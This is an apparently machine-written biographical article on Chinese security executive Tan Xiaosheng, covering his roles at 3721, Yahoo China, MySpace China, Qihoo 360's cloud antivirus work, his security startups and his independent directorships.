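# Tan Xiaosheng: a career from internet engineering to Qihoo 360 and security startups

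## From programming to running technology at internet companies, before 2009

Tan Xiaosheng (谭晓生) is a Chinese software engineer and security executive. From 2009 to 2019 he held senior technical and security posts at Qihoo 360 (360), a Chinese internet security company that is led by Zhou Hongyi and offers free antivirus software. He now chairs Beijing Genius Cyber Tech (赛博英杰), which he founded after leaving 360, according to 石 (2026), *北京赛博英杰科技创始人谭晓生：AI正重塑网安产业，成都有望放大“超级个体”优势*, a report from a cybersecurity event in Chengdu. He is also an independent director (a board member from outside management) at several technology companies. Zonebourse's *Xiao Sheng Tan*, an entry in a stock-market database, lists him in that role at the cloud-computing firm UCloud since 2021. His career is of interest mainly for its range: he wrote programs for stand-alone PCs, ran technology for a keyword-search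 company and a social network, moved into consumer security, and later worked with security startups. The years before 2009 are the worst documented. The sources for them are one paragraph of biography, a few database entries, and news reports about his employers that do not mention him.

### Software for stand-alone computers

Tan received his undergraduate degree from Xi'an Jiaotong University, in north-western China, in 1992, according to Zonebourse. Almost all the information about his next eleven years comes from IEEE TEMS's *Xiaosheng Tan*, a short biography on an engineering society's conference site. Speakers normally supply such texts themselves, so it is probably close to Tan's own account. It lists his workplaces as Xi'an Jiaotong University, Peking University Founder Group, and two Shenzhen firms, MCM and Horson. He worked on antivirus software, copy protection for disks, a disk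 operating system for Chinese characters, and large management information systems. The biography does not match these products to workplaces, and its first date is 2003. The Chinese-character system may have been developed at Founder, which made its name with computer typesetting for Chinese newspapers, but this is a guess. No further information about MCM or Horson is available here.

Each product addressed a well-known problem of the period. Computer viruses appeared in China in the second half of 1989. 黄 wrote in *计算机病毒及其防治*, an early Chinese article on viruses and their prevention, that viruses soon infected most of the country's computers, causing lost data, slow machines, frequent crashes and longer files. The files grew because a virus typically copied its own code into other programs. Antivirus software of that generation searched the disk for byte sequences typical of known viruses.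 It had little chance of detecting a virus that nobody had yet analysed, so its makers had to keep sending out new lists of sequences.

Software came on floppy disks, which anyone with a blank disk could copy in a minute or two. To prevent this, copy-protected disks carried something that ordinary copying could not reproduce, such as a track in a non-standard format or a deliberately damaged spot. The program checked for that mark when it started and would not run without it. A skilled user could defeat the protection by finding and removing the check in the program.

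The Chinese-character system is technically the most interesting of the four. A byte has 256 possible values, which is enough for the Latin alphabet, but China's 1980 national character standard, GB 2312, covers 6,763 characters. Chinese text on a computer therefore uses two bytes per character where English uses one, as China Daily's *Yahoo acquires leading 3721* (2003) was still explaining to readers a decade later. PCs of the time could not display Chinese on their own. To show a letter on the screen, a program running under DOS (the disk operating system of those machines) passed one byte to the display hardware, which fetched the letter's shape from a built-in chip that held no Chinese characters.

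Developers solved this by putting a layer of software between the programs and the hardware. There is no public description of Tan's version, but systems of this kind worked in much the same way. To enter the character 中 ("middle"), for example, a user types its pronunciation, *zhong*, in Latin letters. The layer intercepts the keystrokes before they reach the application, shows a numbered list of characters with that sound, and lets the user choose one. It then passes the application two bytes, 214 and 208. The application stores them as if they were two ordinary letters, so it needs no built-in support for Chinese.

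To display a character, the application sends the two bytes to the screen, and the layer intercepts them. Both values are above 160, higher than any in plain English text, so the layer treats them as a pair. Subtracting 160 from each gives row 54 and column 48 in the standard's grid of 94 rows and 94 columns. A font file stores every character as a pattern of 16 by 16 dots, which takes 32 bytes. The file has 53 full rows and 47 more places before 中, or 53 × 94 + 47 = 5,029 characters, so the pattern for 中 starts 5,029 × 32 = 160,928 bytes into the file. The layer reads the pattern and draws it dot by dot.

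The patterns for 6,763 Chinese characters fill about 216,000 bytes, a third of the 640 kilobytes of memory that DOS normally offered to all programs together. A developer could instead leave the font on the disk, which was slow, or put it on an add-in card, which was expensive. English-language programs that deleted one byte at a time also cut the two-byte characters in half, which could garble the rest of the line.

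Management information systems were different work, closer to what Tan did later. These are the databases in which a large organisation keeps its accounts, stock and staff records, and the main difficulty is letting many people change the same records without corrupting one another's entries. The other three products required close knowledge of the layer beneath an application, where software can intercept what passes between the user and the machine. That skill would have suited his next employer very well, though it is not known whether it got him the job.

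### 3721 and the address bar

Zhou Hongyi founded 3721 in October 1998 so that Chinese people could use the internet in their own language, according to *周鸿祎 Hongyi Zhou* (2011), a profile by the financial news outlet Yicai (第一财经). Web addresses then used Latin letters, which was an obstacle for anyone who knew a company only by its Chinese name. 3721's software attached to Internet Explorer, then the dominant browser, and handled whatever the user typed in the address bar. According to IT World Canada, the name of a particular company or organisation took the user straight to its website, while a general term opened a directory that 3721 maintained. The South China Morning Post's *Yahoo! acquires HK software firm* likened the service to the Yellow Pages.

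Beijing 3721 made its money by selling keywords, which businesses bought so that their names would lead to their sites. China Daily put the company's 2002 revenue at 140 million yuan (about US$17 million) and its profit at 40 million, a margin of nearly 29 per cent. By comparison, Yahoo's Chinese portal had earned 13.6 million yuan from online advertising in seven months. 3721 also claimed that 90 per cent of Chinese internet users used its service, a figure that *Yahoo's $120 Million Search Finds New Symbols* (Berniker, 2003) also attributes to the company. It is unclear what "use" meant, since many people had the software without asking for it.

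The main complaint about 3721's program was that it could install itself when someone visited one of the websites 3721 sponsored. Many shareware programs also included it as a default option. It was even harder to remove, because it ran as several processes, and when a user stopped one, another restarted it. The uninstaller sent people to a web page whose default choice was to keep the program, and files stayed behind even after a successful removal. In 2005 the Beijing Association of Online Media ranked 3721's browser assistant and its keyword program first on a list of Chinese malware.

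The business model partly explains this behaviour. RealNames, an American company with a similar keyword service, had relied on a partnership with Microsoft for its place in the address bar, and it closed in 2002 after Microsoft ended the arrangement. 3721 used its own add-on instead, so the value of its keywords depended on how many computers had the software. This gave the company a strong incentive to get the add-on onto computers and keep it there. It also had competitors. When Yahoo made its offer, Beijing 3721 was in litigation with two of them, the search company Baidu and the China Internet Network Information Centre, the semi-official body in charge of domain names.

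Tan joined in 2003 as director of technology development, which IEEE TEMS treats as his entry into the internet industry. The title suggests he was responsible for engineers and code, but it doesn't show which code. The installation methods were a company practice, and nobody on record attributes them to him. Some may well have predated his arrival.

How Tan came to 3721 is also unclear, although he and Zhou had both been at Xi'an Jiaotong University and Founder. Zhou took a master's degree in systems engineering at the university, then headed a business division at Founder and served as a deputy director of its research and development centre. He turned 22 in 1992, the year of Tan's degree, so the two could easily have been on campus together. But 第一财经 does not date Zhou's time at either institution, IEEE TEMS does not date Tan's, and neither profile mentions the other man. The university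 is large, so attending it is weak evidence that they met. Having both worked at Founder makes an earlier acquaintance more plausible, but they could have been there in different years or departments. No source shows that they knew each other before 2003, when Tan took a technical post at 3721, which Zhou ran.

On 21 November 2003 Yahoo (2003) announced that its Hong Kong subsidiary would buy 3721 Network Software, the Hong Kong company that developed the technology, for up to about US$120 million in cash over two years. Tan had been at 3721 for less than eleven months, even if he started on the first working day of January. Yahoo wanted the address-bar search and the software for two-byte characters, which it hoped to use in other Asian markets. Michael Yin, an analyst at the research firm iResearch, told China Daily that he doubted Yahoo could fit 3721's keyword business into its portal.

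### Yahoo China and MySpace China

Zhou took charge of Yahoo China in March 2004. One of his vice-presidents was Qi Xiangdong, who came from the technical side of the state news agency Xinhua and held the Yahoo post from 2003 to 2005, according to the World Economic Forum's *Qi Xiangdong*. Tan also moved to Yahoo China, first as director of technology development and then as chief technology officer. IEEE TEMS lists the two posts in that order without dates, and Zonebourse lists only a technology directorship, also undated, so it is uncertain whether he became chief technology officer under Zhou or after him.

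The difference matters because Yahoo China changed substantially between 2004 and 2006. In 2004 it was a challenger in search. Yahoo opened a separate Chinese search site, Yisou, weeks after Google had invested in Baidu. The site ran on Yahoo's own search technology, according to ClickZ's *Yahoo! Launches Yisou*. Zhou left in 2005. That year Yahoo invested US$1 billion in the e-commerce company Alibaba for a 40 per cent stake, a deal that GGV Capital (2018) discussed with Yahoo's founder Jerry Yang, and Alibaba took over the running of Yahoo China. The reorganisation was still going on in November 2006, when the unit's president, Xie Wen, resigned 40 days into the job (Campaign Asia, 2006). An Alibaba executive, Zeng Ming, replaced him, according to Search Engine Watch's *Yahoo China's President Xie Wen Resigns After Six Weeks*. A chief technology officer in 2004 would have been building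 a search business with an American parent's money, while one in 2006 would have been keeping systems running under new owners and through changes of president.

Meanwhile, several of Tan's colleagues had gone to 360. Qi founded the company in 2005, and Zhou invested in March 2006 and became its chairman. Fu Sheng, who had been product manager for 3721's keyword service since March 2003, moved there in November 2005, according to Cheetah Mobile's *Board of Directors*. 360's program 360Safe labelled Yahoo Assistant, which had grown out of the assistant software from Zhou's previous company, 3721, as malware, and Yahoo China sued. Yahoo Assistant also deleted 360Safe from users' computers without telling them, and in August 2007 a Beijing court ruled that this was unfair competition. Tan's role in the dispute, if any, is unknown, since he may already have left Yahoo China.

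He next worked at MySpace China, the local version of what was then the world's leading social network, as both chief operating officer and chief technology officer. The dates are again missing, but the company's history narrows them down. Its chief executive, Luo Chuan, came from Microsoft's MSN China in 2006 and released a first test version in April 2007, according to CBS News' *MySpace Adopts Chinese Name "Juyou"*. Unless Tan helped prepare that version, he worked there for at most a little over two years, between that spring and the middle of 2009.

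On paper, the technology post carried authority. *MySpace in China* (2007), a news story preserved on a blog, reports that Luo, the chief executive, described the business as a "locally owned, operated and managed company" in which the American MySpace was one of several shareholders. He said the Chinese team alone would decide on the technology platform and the products. Luo made that promise on launch day, when other foreign internet companies had a poor reputation in China for taking orders from headquarters. If he kept that promise, Tan's department could choose its own software instead of adapting what came from California.

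In June 2007 Luo told reporters that MySpace China would launch an instant-messaging service "as soon as possible", and Chinese media mistakenly reported that the product was called ASAP. *MySpace's Slow Start in China* (2007), another article preserved on a blog, treated the mix-up as typical of the launch. In March 2008 Youku (2008), a Chinese video-sharing site, announced an exclusive agreement to supply MySpace China with videos from Youku's users and the technology to show them. It is not on record whether Tan negotiated the agreement or was involved in the messaging service, or how many staff he managed at MySpace China or Yahoo. The biographies include none of his own recollections of either company.

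By April 2009 the American parent, MySpace, was falling behind Facebook and had replaced its chief executive, as Ortutay (2009) reported in *Former Facebook exec Van Natta to be MySpace CEO*. Tan may have left for unrelated reasons. According to Zonebourse, he started his next job in July 2009 at Beijing Qihu Technology, a 360 company, where he again worked in a business that Zhou ran.

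## Ten years at Qihoo 360, 2009 to 2019

Tan and Zhou may have known each other since their student days. Zhou received his bachelor's degree from Xi'an Jiaotong University in 1992, the same year as Tan, and worked at Founder from 1995 to 1998, according to 10jqka, a Chinese financial-data site.

The company's main product in 2009 was 360 Safe, a free security program for PCs. Interfax's *Qihoo launches first cloud security product in China* put its users at about 240 million and its share of the Chinese internet security market at 70 per cent. The report is dated 17 September, with no year, but the number of users fits 2009. Zhou promised to keep the program free because, he said, everyone online needed security.

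### How a free product made money

360 earned its money mainly from online advertising and value-added services (paid extras, such as games), according to the World Economic Forum's *Qihoo 360 Technology Co. (Qihoo 360)*. The free antivirus program helped bring in advertising money through 360's browser. People who already had 360's security software also installed the browser, which opened on a page of links where websites paid for places. Qihoo 360 reported that its browsers reached 41 per cent of users at the end of 2010 and 59.5 per cent a year later. In the first quarter of 2014, it counted 122 million daily visitors to the start page and its sub-pages, and about 772 million clicks a day, or roughly six per visitor.

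Qihoo 360 was not yet profitable when Tan joined. Excluding share-based pay, it lost US$585,000 in the first quarter of 2010 and earned US$6.6 million in the same quarter of 2011. In the second quarter of 2015 it had revenue of US$438.3 million and net income of US$81.4 million, according to China Internet Watch. Like 3721's, its income depended on how many computers had its software, but unlike 3721's, the software did something that most people wanted.

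Qihoo 360's user figures use different measures. The World Economic Forum gives 339 million monthly active users for January 2011, or 85.8 per cent of China's internet users. The company reported 345 million for March 2011, which it described as a rise of 19 per cent from 290 million at the end of 2010. Together, these figures would mean a gain of nearly 50 million users in one month, so the 290 million may belong to an earlier date. Monthly active users passed 400 million at the end of 2011 and reached 514 million in the second quarter of 2015. The total number of smartphone users with the company's main mobile security product, counted separately, rose from 275 million in March 2013 to 538 million a year later. In December 2018, near the end of Tan's time there, 360's PC security products had a market penetration of 96.98 per cent, according to a September 2019 stockbroker's report by 黄.

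### One unknown file

IEEE TEMS lists Tan's specialities at 360 as cloud computing infrastructure, information security and search engineering. Cloud-based antivirus combines the first two by checking files against records on the vendor's servers as well as on the user's computer.

Zhou argued that keeping the list of known threats on a server would protect users faster. By 2009 the main threat was the trojan, a harmful program that poses as a useful one, and he said tens of thousands of new ones appeared every day. An antivirus program that kept its whole list on the PC was out of date soon after each update. With the list on a server, 360 could add a new trojan once and protect every connected computer at the same time.

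In his slides *Realize Innovation of Cyber-Security with Big Data*, which have figures up to mid-2014, Qi described the main parts of the system but did not give their exact order. The sequence below is the usual one for software of this kind.

Suppose someone downloads a small game from a forum, and the file is new to every computer running 360's software. The program on the PC first calculates a fingerprint of the file, a short number that depends on every byte in it. MD5, one common method, produces 16 bytes for a file of any size, and changing one byte of the file gives a completely different result. The PC then sends the fingerprint to 360's servers, which is much quicker than sending the game.

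The servers check the fingerprint against two lists. According to Qi, the black list held more than 1 billion samples of harmful programs, and the white list held about 50 million normal files, which covered the operating systems and applications of over 99 per cent of internet users. The program blocks files on the black list and skips further checks for those on the white list. Zhou said 360 Safe was nearly ten times faster than other antivirus software. Skipping these checks probably accounts for much of the speed he advertised, since most files on a typical PC are common ones.

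The new game is on neither list, so the system has to judge it by its features. This was the job of QVM, short for Qihoo Support Vector Machine. A support vector machine is a machine-learning method for sorting things into two groups. Engineers turn each file into a list of numbers, x₁, x₂ and so on, which might record how much of the file is compressed or which Windows functions it uses. They then train the system on files that they already know to be safe or harmful. Training sets a weight for each number, and a constant b, so as to leave the widest possible gap between the two groups. In the simplest version, the score of a new file is

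w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b

and a score above zero puts the file on the harmful side. Qi called QVM an "AI engine" and published neither its features nor its error rate in the slides.

QVM makes up for the main weakness of the lists. A trojan's maker can give each victim's copy a new fingerprint by changing one byte, but that barely changes the numbers used to calculate the score.

If the score is close to zero, the game may run under observation. 360's "active defense" monitored files, running processes, network traffic and the registry, where Windows keeps its settings. A game looks suspicious if it sets itself to start with Windows and then contacts an unfamiliar server. The servers can also track how the file spreads, because each computer that encounters it sends in the same fingerprint. Qi said that malware spreads in a sudden surge, while normal software spreads slowly. This clue is useful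 but unreliable, since a popular new release can surge too.

Finally, 360 collects a copy of the file for analysis and adds its fingerprint to one of the lists. The next person who downloads the game gets an answer from the first lookup.

### The servers behind it

Qi reported more than 50 billion queries a day and more than 10,000 servers. That averages about 580,000 queries a second, or 58 per server, which is a light load. The lists were not especially large either. At 16 bytes each, 1.05 billion fingerprints take up about 17 gigabytes, which one well-equipped machine of the time could hold in memory. Storing and analysing the samples was probably more demanding, because 360 took in 10 terabytes of new sample data a day (assuming that is what Qi's "10T" means), or about 3.7 petabytes a year.

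Qi presented China's low infection rate as evidence that free security software worked. He cited a Microsoft report for 2013 that put the rate at 0.6 infected PCs per thousand, a tenth of the world average. This evidence is weaker than it looks because Microsoft based such rates on its own removal tool, which looked for malware common worldwide and could miss programs that circulated only in China.

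Laboratory tests give a mixed picture of 360's own engines. Qihoo 360 says its antivirus program uses several scan engines, and some of these came from other companies. According to AV-TEST's *Qihoo 360*, the German laboratory tested two versions of 360 Total Security in October 2017. The program scored 16.7 out of 100 for protection with its default engine and 66.7 with added engines from Avira and Bitdefender. Both versions scored 58.3 for usability, a category that mainly reflects false alarms. Another product, 360 AntiVirus, had scored between 91.7 and 100 for protection in four tests in 2016, though the results do not show which engines it used. Lists built from Chinese users' computers may also perform poorly against malware that a laboratory collects from around the world.

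It is hard to say how much of this was Tan's work. 360 Safe 6.0, the first version with the cloud engine, came out on 15 September, at most eleven weeks after he joined if the year was 2009, so other people must have designed most of it. He had much more time to influence the later expansion to thousands of servers, which fits his stated speciality in infrastructure, but Qi does not mention him in the slides.

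The same speciality may have included the computing capacity that 360 sold to outside customers. The company ran about 10,000 paid virtual private servers, according to its *Qihoo360 Xen-project pre-disclosure list member application*, which gives no date. Xen is software that divides one physical machine into several virtual ones, so a flaw in it could let one customer reach another's data. Companies on the pre-disclosure list learn of such flaws before the public. In the application, 360 admitted that it did not meet the list's requirement for "large-scale users" but argued that it qualified as a public hosting provider. The application does not mention Tan either.

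Search engineering followed naturally from Tan's years at 3721 and Yahoo China. 360 opened its own web search engine in August 2012. Search and cloud-based antivirus share a technical problem, since both must find one entry among a very large number, across many servers, in a fraction of a second. Tan's position in the search business is not on record.

### Vice president, technology president or chief technology officer

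Tan's other titles at 360 are better documented than that of chief technology officer, which people often give him. Zonebourse lists him as vice president and chief security officer (the executive responsible for protecting a company's systems and data) of Beijing Qihu Technology from July 2009 to July 2015, and as deputy general manager of 360 Security Technology, the company listed in Shanghai, from February 2018 to March 2019. His 2019 IEEE TEMS biography calls him "Technology President and Chief Security Officer of 360 Group" and adds that he was a special consultant to the cybersecurity bureau of the Ministry of Public Security.

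These titles are compatible. Deputy general manager is a formal office under Chinese company law, which a listed company has to disclose, while technology president was probably his working title inside the group. The Chinese for "technology president" was likely 技术总裁, which a translator could easily turn into "chief technology officer". That would explain the popular version, though it is a guess.

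10jqka's copy of the New York-listed parent's April 2016 list of directors and officers includes neither Tan nor a chief technology officer, so it does not support the popular version. The most senior technical person listed is Cao Shu (曹曙), director and chief engineer. The list also has no chief security officer, so the parent may not have counted that post among its top offices. Still, the list is a reason to be cautious about crediting Tan with 360's technology as a whole.

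Zonebourse lists no post for Tan at 360 between July 2015 and February 2018, only a board seat at the carmaker Chongqing Changan Automobile from March 2016. 360 was unlisted for part of that time. Zhou took the company off the New York Stock Exchange and merged it into a Chinese shell company, whose shares began trading in Shanghai in February 2018, according to KrASIA's *Chinese IT security firm 360 plans bold moves into enterprise-level security software*. A database that relies on listed companies' disclosures would have little information about 360's executives while it was unlisted. Tan most likely stayed at 360 throughout, since IEEE TEMS mentions no other employer between 2009 and Genius Cyber Tech. The starting date of his security title is less certain, because Zonebourse gives one title for all six years and he could have received it after 2009.

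Neither profile lists a privacy post, but Qihu 360's *Privacy Policy* for the website 360Go refers questions to an unnamed "chief privacy executive". The job would have suited a chief security officer, and Tan may have held it, but the policy doesn't show that he did.

### Criticism, research and two awards

This kind of antivirus software raises privacy concerns because each lookup gives the company information about what is on a user's computer, and collecting a sample can mean copying the file. The argument for collecting this data is that the system needs it from many computers to recognise a new trojan quickly. The South China Morning Post's *Qihoo 360, China’s biggest cybersecurity firm, wants to become China’s cyberwarfare defender* noted in 2019 that 360 had also attracted complaints about bloatware, or unwanted extra software. Qi had presented the company as defending users against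 such software. By his figures, it blocked 2 billion installations of bundled software a year, and its free products saved users 40 to 80 billion yuan annually. Tan does not appear on either side of these arguments, so there is no basis for attributing the practices or the company's defence of them to him.

The same goes for 360's security research. Qi said that the company had reported more flaws to Microsoft than any other security firm and had received 39 open letters of thanks. Tan's title covers protecting 360's own systems, but not finding flaws in other companies' software.

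He received two personal awards while at 360, both listed in his IEEE TEMS biography. It describes him as "top of Zhong Guan Cun's leading talents" in 2012. Zhongguancun is Beijing's main technology district, and the phrase is probably a loose translation of a title for "high-end leading talent" that many people held, so it does not necessarily mean that he ranked first. In 2018 the China Internet Development Foundation named him an outstanding cybersecurity talent. The biography gives no reasons for either award.

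### March 2019 and the split with Qi An Xin

Tan was deputy general manager until March 2019, according to Zonebourse. The following month, Qi separated Qi An Xin, the group's corporate security business, from the rest of 360, according to *Spat Grows Between Internet Security-Firm Bigwigs* (Ye and Zhao, 2019).

The separation developed over several years. According to 10jqka, Qi had chaired the business since June 2014 and had stopped being president of 360 in June 2016. The business kept the 360 name until late in the separation. On 4 March 2019, 360 Enterprise Security Group's *360 Enterprise Security Solutions Appear at RSAC2019* (2019) was still promoting it under that name as the representative of 36 Chinese companies at a security conference in San Francisco.

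The split was profitable for 360 in the short run. The company sold its entire stake in Qi An Xin during 2019 and recorded a gain of about 2.98 billion yuan, according to 格隆匯's *三六零(601360.SH)2019年度扣非淨利潤預增0.04%至11%*. It expected its net profit for the year to rise by 62 to 79 per cent, but by at most 11 per cent excluding one-off items.

Losing that business also left 360 with a gap in serving companies and government bodies, which were Qi An Xin's customers. Zhou wanted 360 to serve them too. KrASIA reported that he told staff 360 would try to invest in 50 or even more than 100 security startups and hoped to take ten of them public. In June 2019, 360 announced it had won a contract worth 239.5 million yuan for a cybersecurity industrial park in Chongqing. By August, Ye and Zhao were describing a worsening relationship between Zhou and Qi.

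Tan had worked alongside both men, and he left only weeks before the split. Neither IEEE TEMS nor Zonebourse gives a reason for his leaving, so it is unclear whether the two events are connected. The March date may mark only the end of his formal office at the listed company, and he could have stayed on for a time in another role. Before the end of 2019 he was founder, chairman and chief executive of Genius Cyber Tech.

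## Security startups, company boards and associations

Tan has run Genius Cyber Tech since March 2019, the month he gave up his post at 360's listed company. He gives the date in *2025 年度独立董事述职报告* (谭, 2026), his annual report to shareholders of Hangzhou DPtech, a network-security company where he is an independent director. Such reports list a director's other posts so that shareholders can judge his independence, which makes this one the best record of his work after 360. It also confirms that his Chinese title at 360 was 技术总裁 (technology president).

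### Genius Cyber Tech and the investment partnerships

Tan is formally the executive director and general manager of Genius Cyber Tech. IEEE TEMS and 石 call him "chairman", but this is probably a courtesy title, since a small Chinese company can have a single executive director instead of a board. Neither they nor Tan describe what the company sells, who its customers are or how much it earns. The best clue to its business is the list of posts Tan still held outside listed companies in April 2026.

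| Since | Organisation | Tan's post |
|---|---|---|
| March 2019 | Beijing Genius Cyber Tech (赛博英杰) | Executive director, general manager |
| July 2019 | Beijing Jingshuo Information Technology (景铄) | Executive director, general manager |
| November 2019 | Jingyunhui (Beijing) Investment (菁云慧) | Executive director, general manager |
| February 2020 | Two investment partnerships in Hengqin (赛博英杰 and 赛博英豪) | Executive partner of both |
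| May 2020 | Zhengzhou Jing'an Network Technology (景安) | Director |
| October 2020 | Qingchuang Lingwu (Beijing) Technology (清创领悟) | Supervisor |
| December 2021 | Yunji Smart Engineering (云基) | Director |
| May 2022 | Beijing Shuanxing Technology (数安行) | Director |
| April 2023 | Beijing Huayun'an Information Technology (华云安) | Director |

The Hengqin partnerships are the strongest sign that Tan invests as well as advises. One has the same Chinese name as Genius Cyber Tech, and the other's name differs by one character. Both are limited partnerships, in which one partner makes the decisions and is liable for all the debts, while the others can lose only the money they put in. If one of the partnerships bought a stake in a startup, Tan would vote that stake and decide when to sell it, and the partners would share the proceeds under their agreement.

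It is unclear whose money is in the two partnerships. Chinese law allows only companies and partnerships to manage registered private funds, and Tan runs these two in his own name. This suggests that the money belongs to him and his associates, though such a partnership can also hire a separate manager. His account doesn't give their size or holdings, so they may also be shells that hold very little. Genius Cyber Tech may well earn its income from advising founders, but no document confirms this.

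Two of the companies in the table, Shuanxing and Huayun'an, are security startups. Tan or one of his partnerships may own shares in them, since investors in a young company often ask for a board seat, but founders also give seats to experienced advisers. Tan has been involved longer with Shuanxing, whose name abbreviates the Chinese for "data security". He joined its board in May 2022 and was still there almost four years later, so the company survived at least that long. In his account, he does not mention its funding, its sales or what he did for it. Jing'an and Yunji are joint-stock companies, a form that suits larger businesses, and there is no good reason to count them among his startups.

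### What Tan looked for in a startup in 2026

On 15 September 2026, Tan spoke to reporters in Chengdu at the opening of the city's National Cybersecurity Publicity Week events. 石 reported him as saying that generative AI (systems that produce text or program code) had affected the security industry more than anything else in the past 40 years. That period covers his whole career, including the spread of free, cloud-based antivirus software at 360. He argued that AI had moved from giving engineers suggestions to doing part of their work, such as running tools, judging evidence and helping to respond to attacks.

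His first example was source-code audit, the search for security flaws in the text of a program. Suppose a customer of an online shop types in an order number, which the program puts into a database command. An attacker could type part of a command instead and read other people's orders. An audit tool follows the customer's input through the program and warns if it reaches the database unchecked. If a programmer wrote a check in another file under an odd name, a tool with fixed rules will often miss it and raise a false warning, while a language model can read the check and work out what it does.

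Tan said AI had made this work faster and more accurate, but 石's article gives no figures for how well these products work. To judge a model, a customer needs to know what share of the false warnings and what share of the real ones it removes. Suppose a tool raises 1,000 warnings, of which 50 are real. A model that removes 90 per cent of the false warnings and 2 per cent of the real ones leaves an engineer 144 to read (95 false and 49 real) and misses one flaw. If it removed 20 per cent of the real ones instead, the engineer would read 135 and miss ten. The saving in time is almost the same, so a customer who sees only the shorter list can't tell which model is better.

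Data classification means sorting an organisation's records by subject and sensitivity, which companies in China do partly to comply with data-security law. A simple rule can recognise a column of mobile numbers, because they all have 11 digits, but it is little help with a column called "f07" that contains notes typed by a clinic's receptionists, some of them about diagnoses. Someone used to have to read such columns, and Tan said the work often took a long time. A model can read a sample and suggest "health data, sensitive", leaving a person to confirm the label. Given Shuanxing's name, Tan may have had one of his own companies in mind.

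His most ambitious example was the security operations centre (SOC), the team and software that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. If an accountant's account logs in from a new city at three in the morning, for example, an analyst would check whether she is travelling, whether the laptop is hers and what the account did next. In an AI-run SOC, the software makes these checks. It closes the alert if she is on a business trip with her usual laptop, and otherwise it might lock the account and call a person. Tan said new systems could handle a considerable share of alerts from start to finish. However, if an attacker had stolen the laptop on that trip, the software would close the alert without anyone reviewing it.

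Tan concluded from these examples that standard products seldom fit a customer's needs exactly, so solving the problem usually takes a product plus services. Services are expensive because they take up experts' time, and AI reduces that time. He therefore thought that a small team could do well by combining standard products, its own experience and AI, as long as it made a profit and kept improving. He also expected more one-person companies, especially in specialist services and in attack-and-defence work, and thought they could try out products with customers in Chengdu before selling them across China. Tan was speaking at a Chengdu event and sits on the boards of small security companies, so he had reasons to be optimistic about the city and about small companies.

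In his 2019 plan for 360 to back dozens of startups, Zhou measured success differently, by the number that went public. An investor who expects most startups to fail needs a few very large successes to cover the losses on the rest, and a profitable firm of five people will rarely be one of them. Such a firm can give its founders a good living and still be a poor investment for anybody else. That is awkward for Tan if the Hengqin partnerships hold shares in startups that neither pay dividends nor find a buyer.

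Industry conditions give his view some support. Qi An Xin (奇安信) counted 20 Chinese security projects that had raised money at least twice in 2021, but by April 2024 its startup programme was writing that many people were worried about the industry's prospects. A company that lives on its own profits is safer when further funding is uncertain. This is an argument for being profitable, though, and a large company can be profitable too.

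Large companies can also buy the same AI. In a 2021 recruitment brochure, DPtech (迪普科技) reported more than 1,500 employees, 27 offices across China and over 10,000 customers, including government bodies and telecoms operators. It spent at least 20 per cent of its revenue on research and development and held many official qualifications. A three-person firm can't quickly match those resources and credentials, however good its software. Tan advised small teams to solve particular problems rather than compete with big companies on standard products. This is sensible, but it leaves them the smaller part of the market, and the interview includes no data on how many such firms make money.

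### Seats on listed companies' boards

An independent director's job is to supervise the managers, give expert advice and protect small shareholders. The rules are much the same at every listed Chinese company. Under those that Urovo, a Shenzhen company, adopted in April 2025, independent directors must fill at least a third of the board, and at least one of them must be an accounting professional. They cannot hold any other post at the company, or have any interest in it or its main shareholders that could affect their judgement.

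Tan's first such seat was at the carmaker Chongqing Changan Automobile, from 23 March 2016, according to Zonebourse. *独立董事 2017 年年度述职报告* (刘, 李 and colleagues, 2018), written by Changan's independent directors, including Tan, records that he took part remotely in all 12 board meetings in 2017. He was still an independent director there in 2019, according to *独立董事 2019 年年度述职报告* (刘, 李 and colleagues, 2020), so the seat overlapped first with his job at 360 and then with the early years of Genius Cyber Tech.

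At one of his last meetings there, on 20 May 2022, Changan's board considered an agreement with a finance company that belonged to the same state-owned group as the carmaker. According to Changan's announcement, its deposits there would be limited to 20 billion yuan a day, about a quarter of the finance company's total assets at the end of 2021. Such arrangements carry a risk for small shareholders because a parent group can use them to get at a subsidiary's cash on easy terms. The independent directors reviewed the agreement before the meeting and judged the prices fair. All 15 directors attended. Six with ties to the group abstained, and the other nine, including Tan, voted in favour.

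At the same meeting, the board received resignations from Tan and three colleagues, who were leaving because they had served six consecutive years, the maximum allowed. If Zonebourse has the right starting date, Tan was already two months over the limit. He had to stay until shareholders elected successors, because the four departures would have left the board with too few independent directors and no accountant among them. Zonebourse dates his departure to 1 June 2022. He owned no Changan shares when he resigned.

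By then he had a second board seat, at the cloud-computing company UCloud, which he still listed as current in April 2026. He would reach the six-year limit there in August 2027. UCloud had accumulated losses of about 2.06 billion yuan by the end of 2025 and paid no dividend for the year, according to 优刻得's *2025 年年度报告* (2026). Some of its shares carry extra voting rights, which makes it harder for ordinary shareholders to outvote the holders of those shares and gives the independent directors more to do.

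In June 2026 UCloud's three independent directors met to consider changes to a planned sale of new shares to selected investors. Such a sale reduces other shareholders' percentage of the company. The directors had to vote before the full board did, and they approved all five proposals unanimously, according to their resolution. It doesn't name them, but Tan was almost certainly one of the three unless he had left since April.

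Tan has been an independent director of DPtech since 16 May 2023. He chairs the pay committee and sits on the nomination committee. He reported that in 2025 he attended all three board meetings, voted for every proposal and met the requirement to work 15 days on site. DPtech's April 2025 pay plan gives independent directors a fixed allowance.

DPtech is also the board seat closest to Tan's work with startups. When he joined its board he was already a director of Shuanxing and Huayun'an, and he advises DPtech on the strategy of its security business. The three companies could become competitors, customers or partners, and he might learn things on one board that would be useful on another. Tan states that he meets the independence requirements and has no conflicting interest in DPtech or its main shareholders. The usual tests support him, but their scope is limited. Changan's 2022 form for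 new candidates covered shareholdings, jobs with major shareholders, paid services and important business dealings with the company, but not seats at other firms in the same industry. Chinese company law forbids directors to run a competing business without approval, though sitting on a startup's board may not count as running it. There is no evidence that Tan misused his position.

The fourth directorship is doubtful. Zonebourse lists him, without dates, as an independent non-executive director of Baishan Cloud Holdings, but Tan left the company out of his list in April 2026. He may have resigned by then, or Baishan Cloud may have named him for a Hong Kong stock-market listing that had not yet happened, since "independent non-executive director" is the usual term there.

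Even with Baishan Cloud, Tan would be within the limits on listed boards. Changan's 2022 form set a maximum of five listed companies in China and abroad. The State Council, China's cabinet, reformed the system in 2023, and Changan cited the reform when it revised its charter that July. Urovo's later rulebook allows three domestic listed companies in principle. As far as the dates show, Tan has never sat on more than two listed boards at once. Candidates also had to state on Changan's form whether they were directors, supervisors or senior managers at more than five companies, and had space to explain. In April 2026 Tan had posts at ten companies, besides the two partnerships.

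### The computer federation, the ministry and conferences

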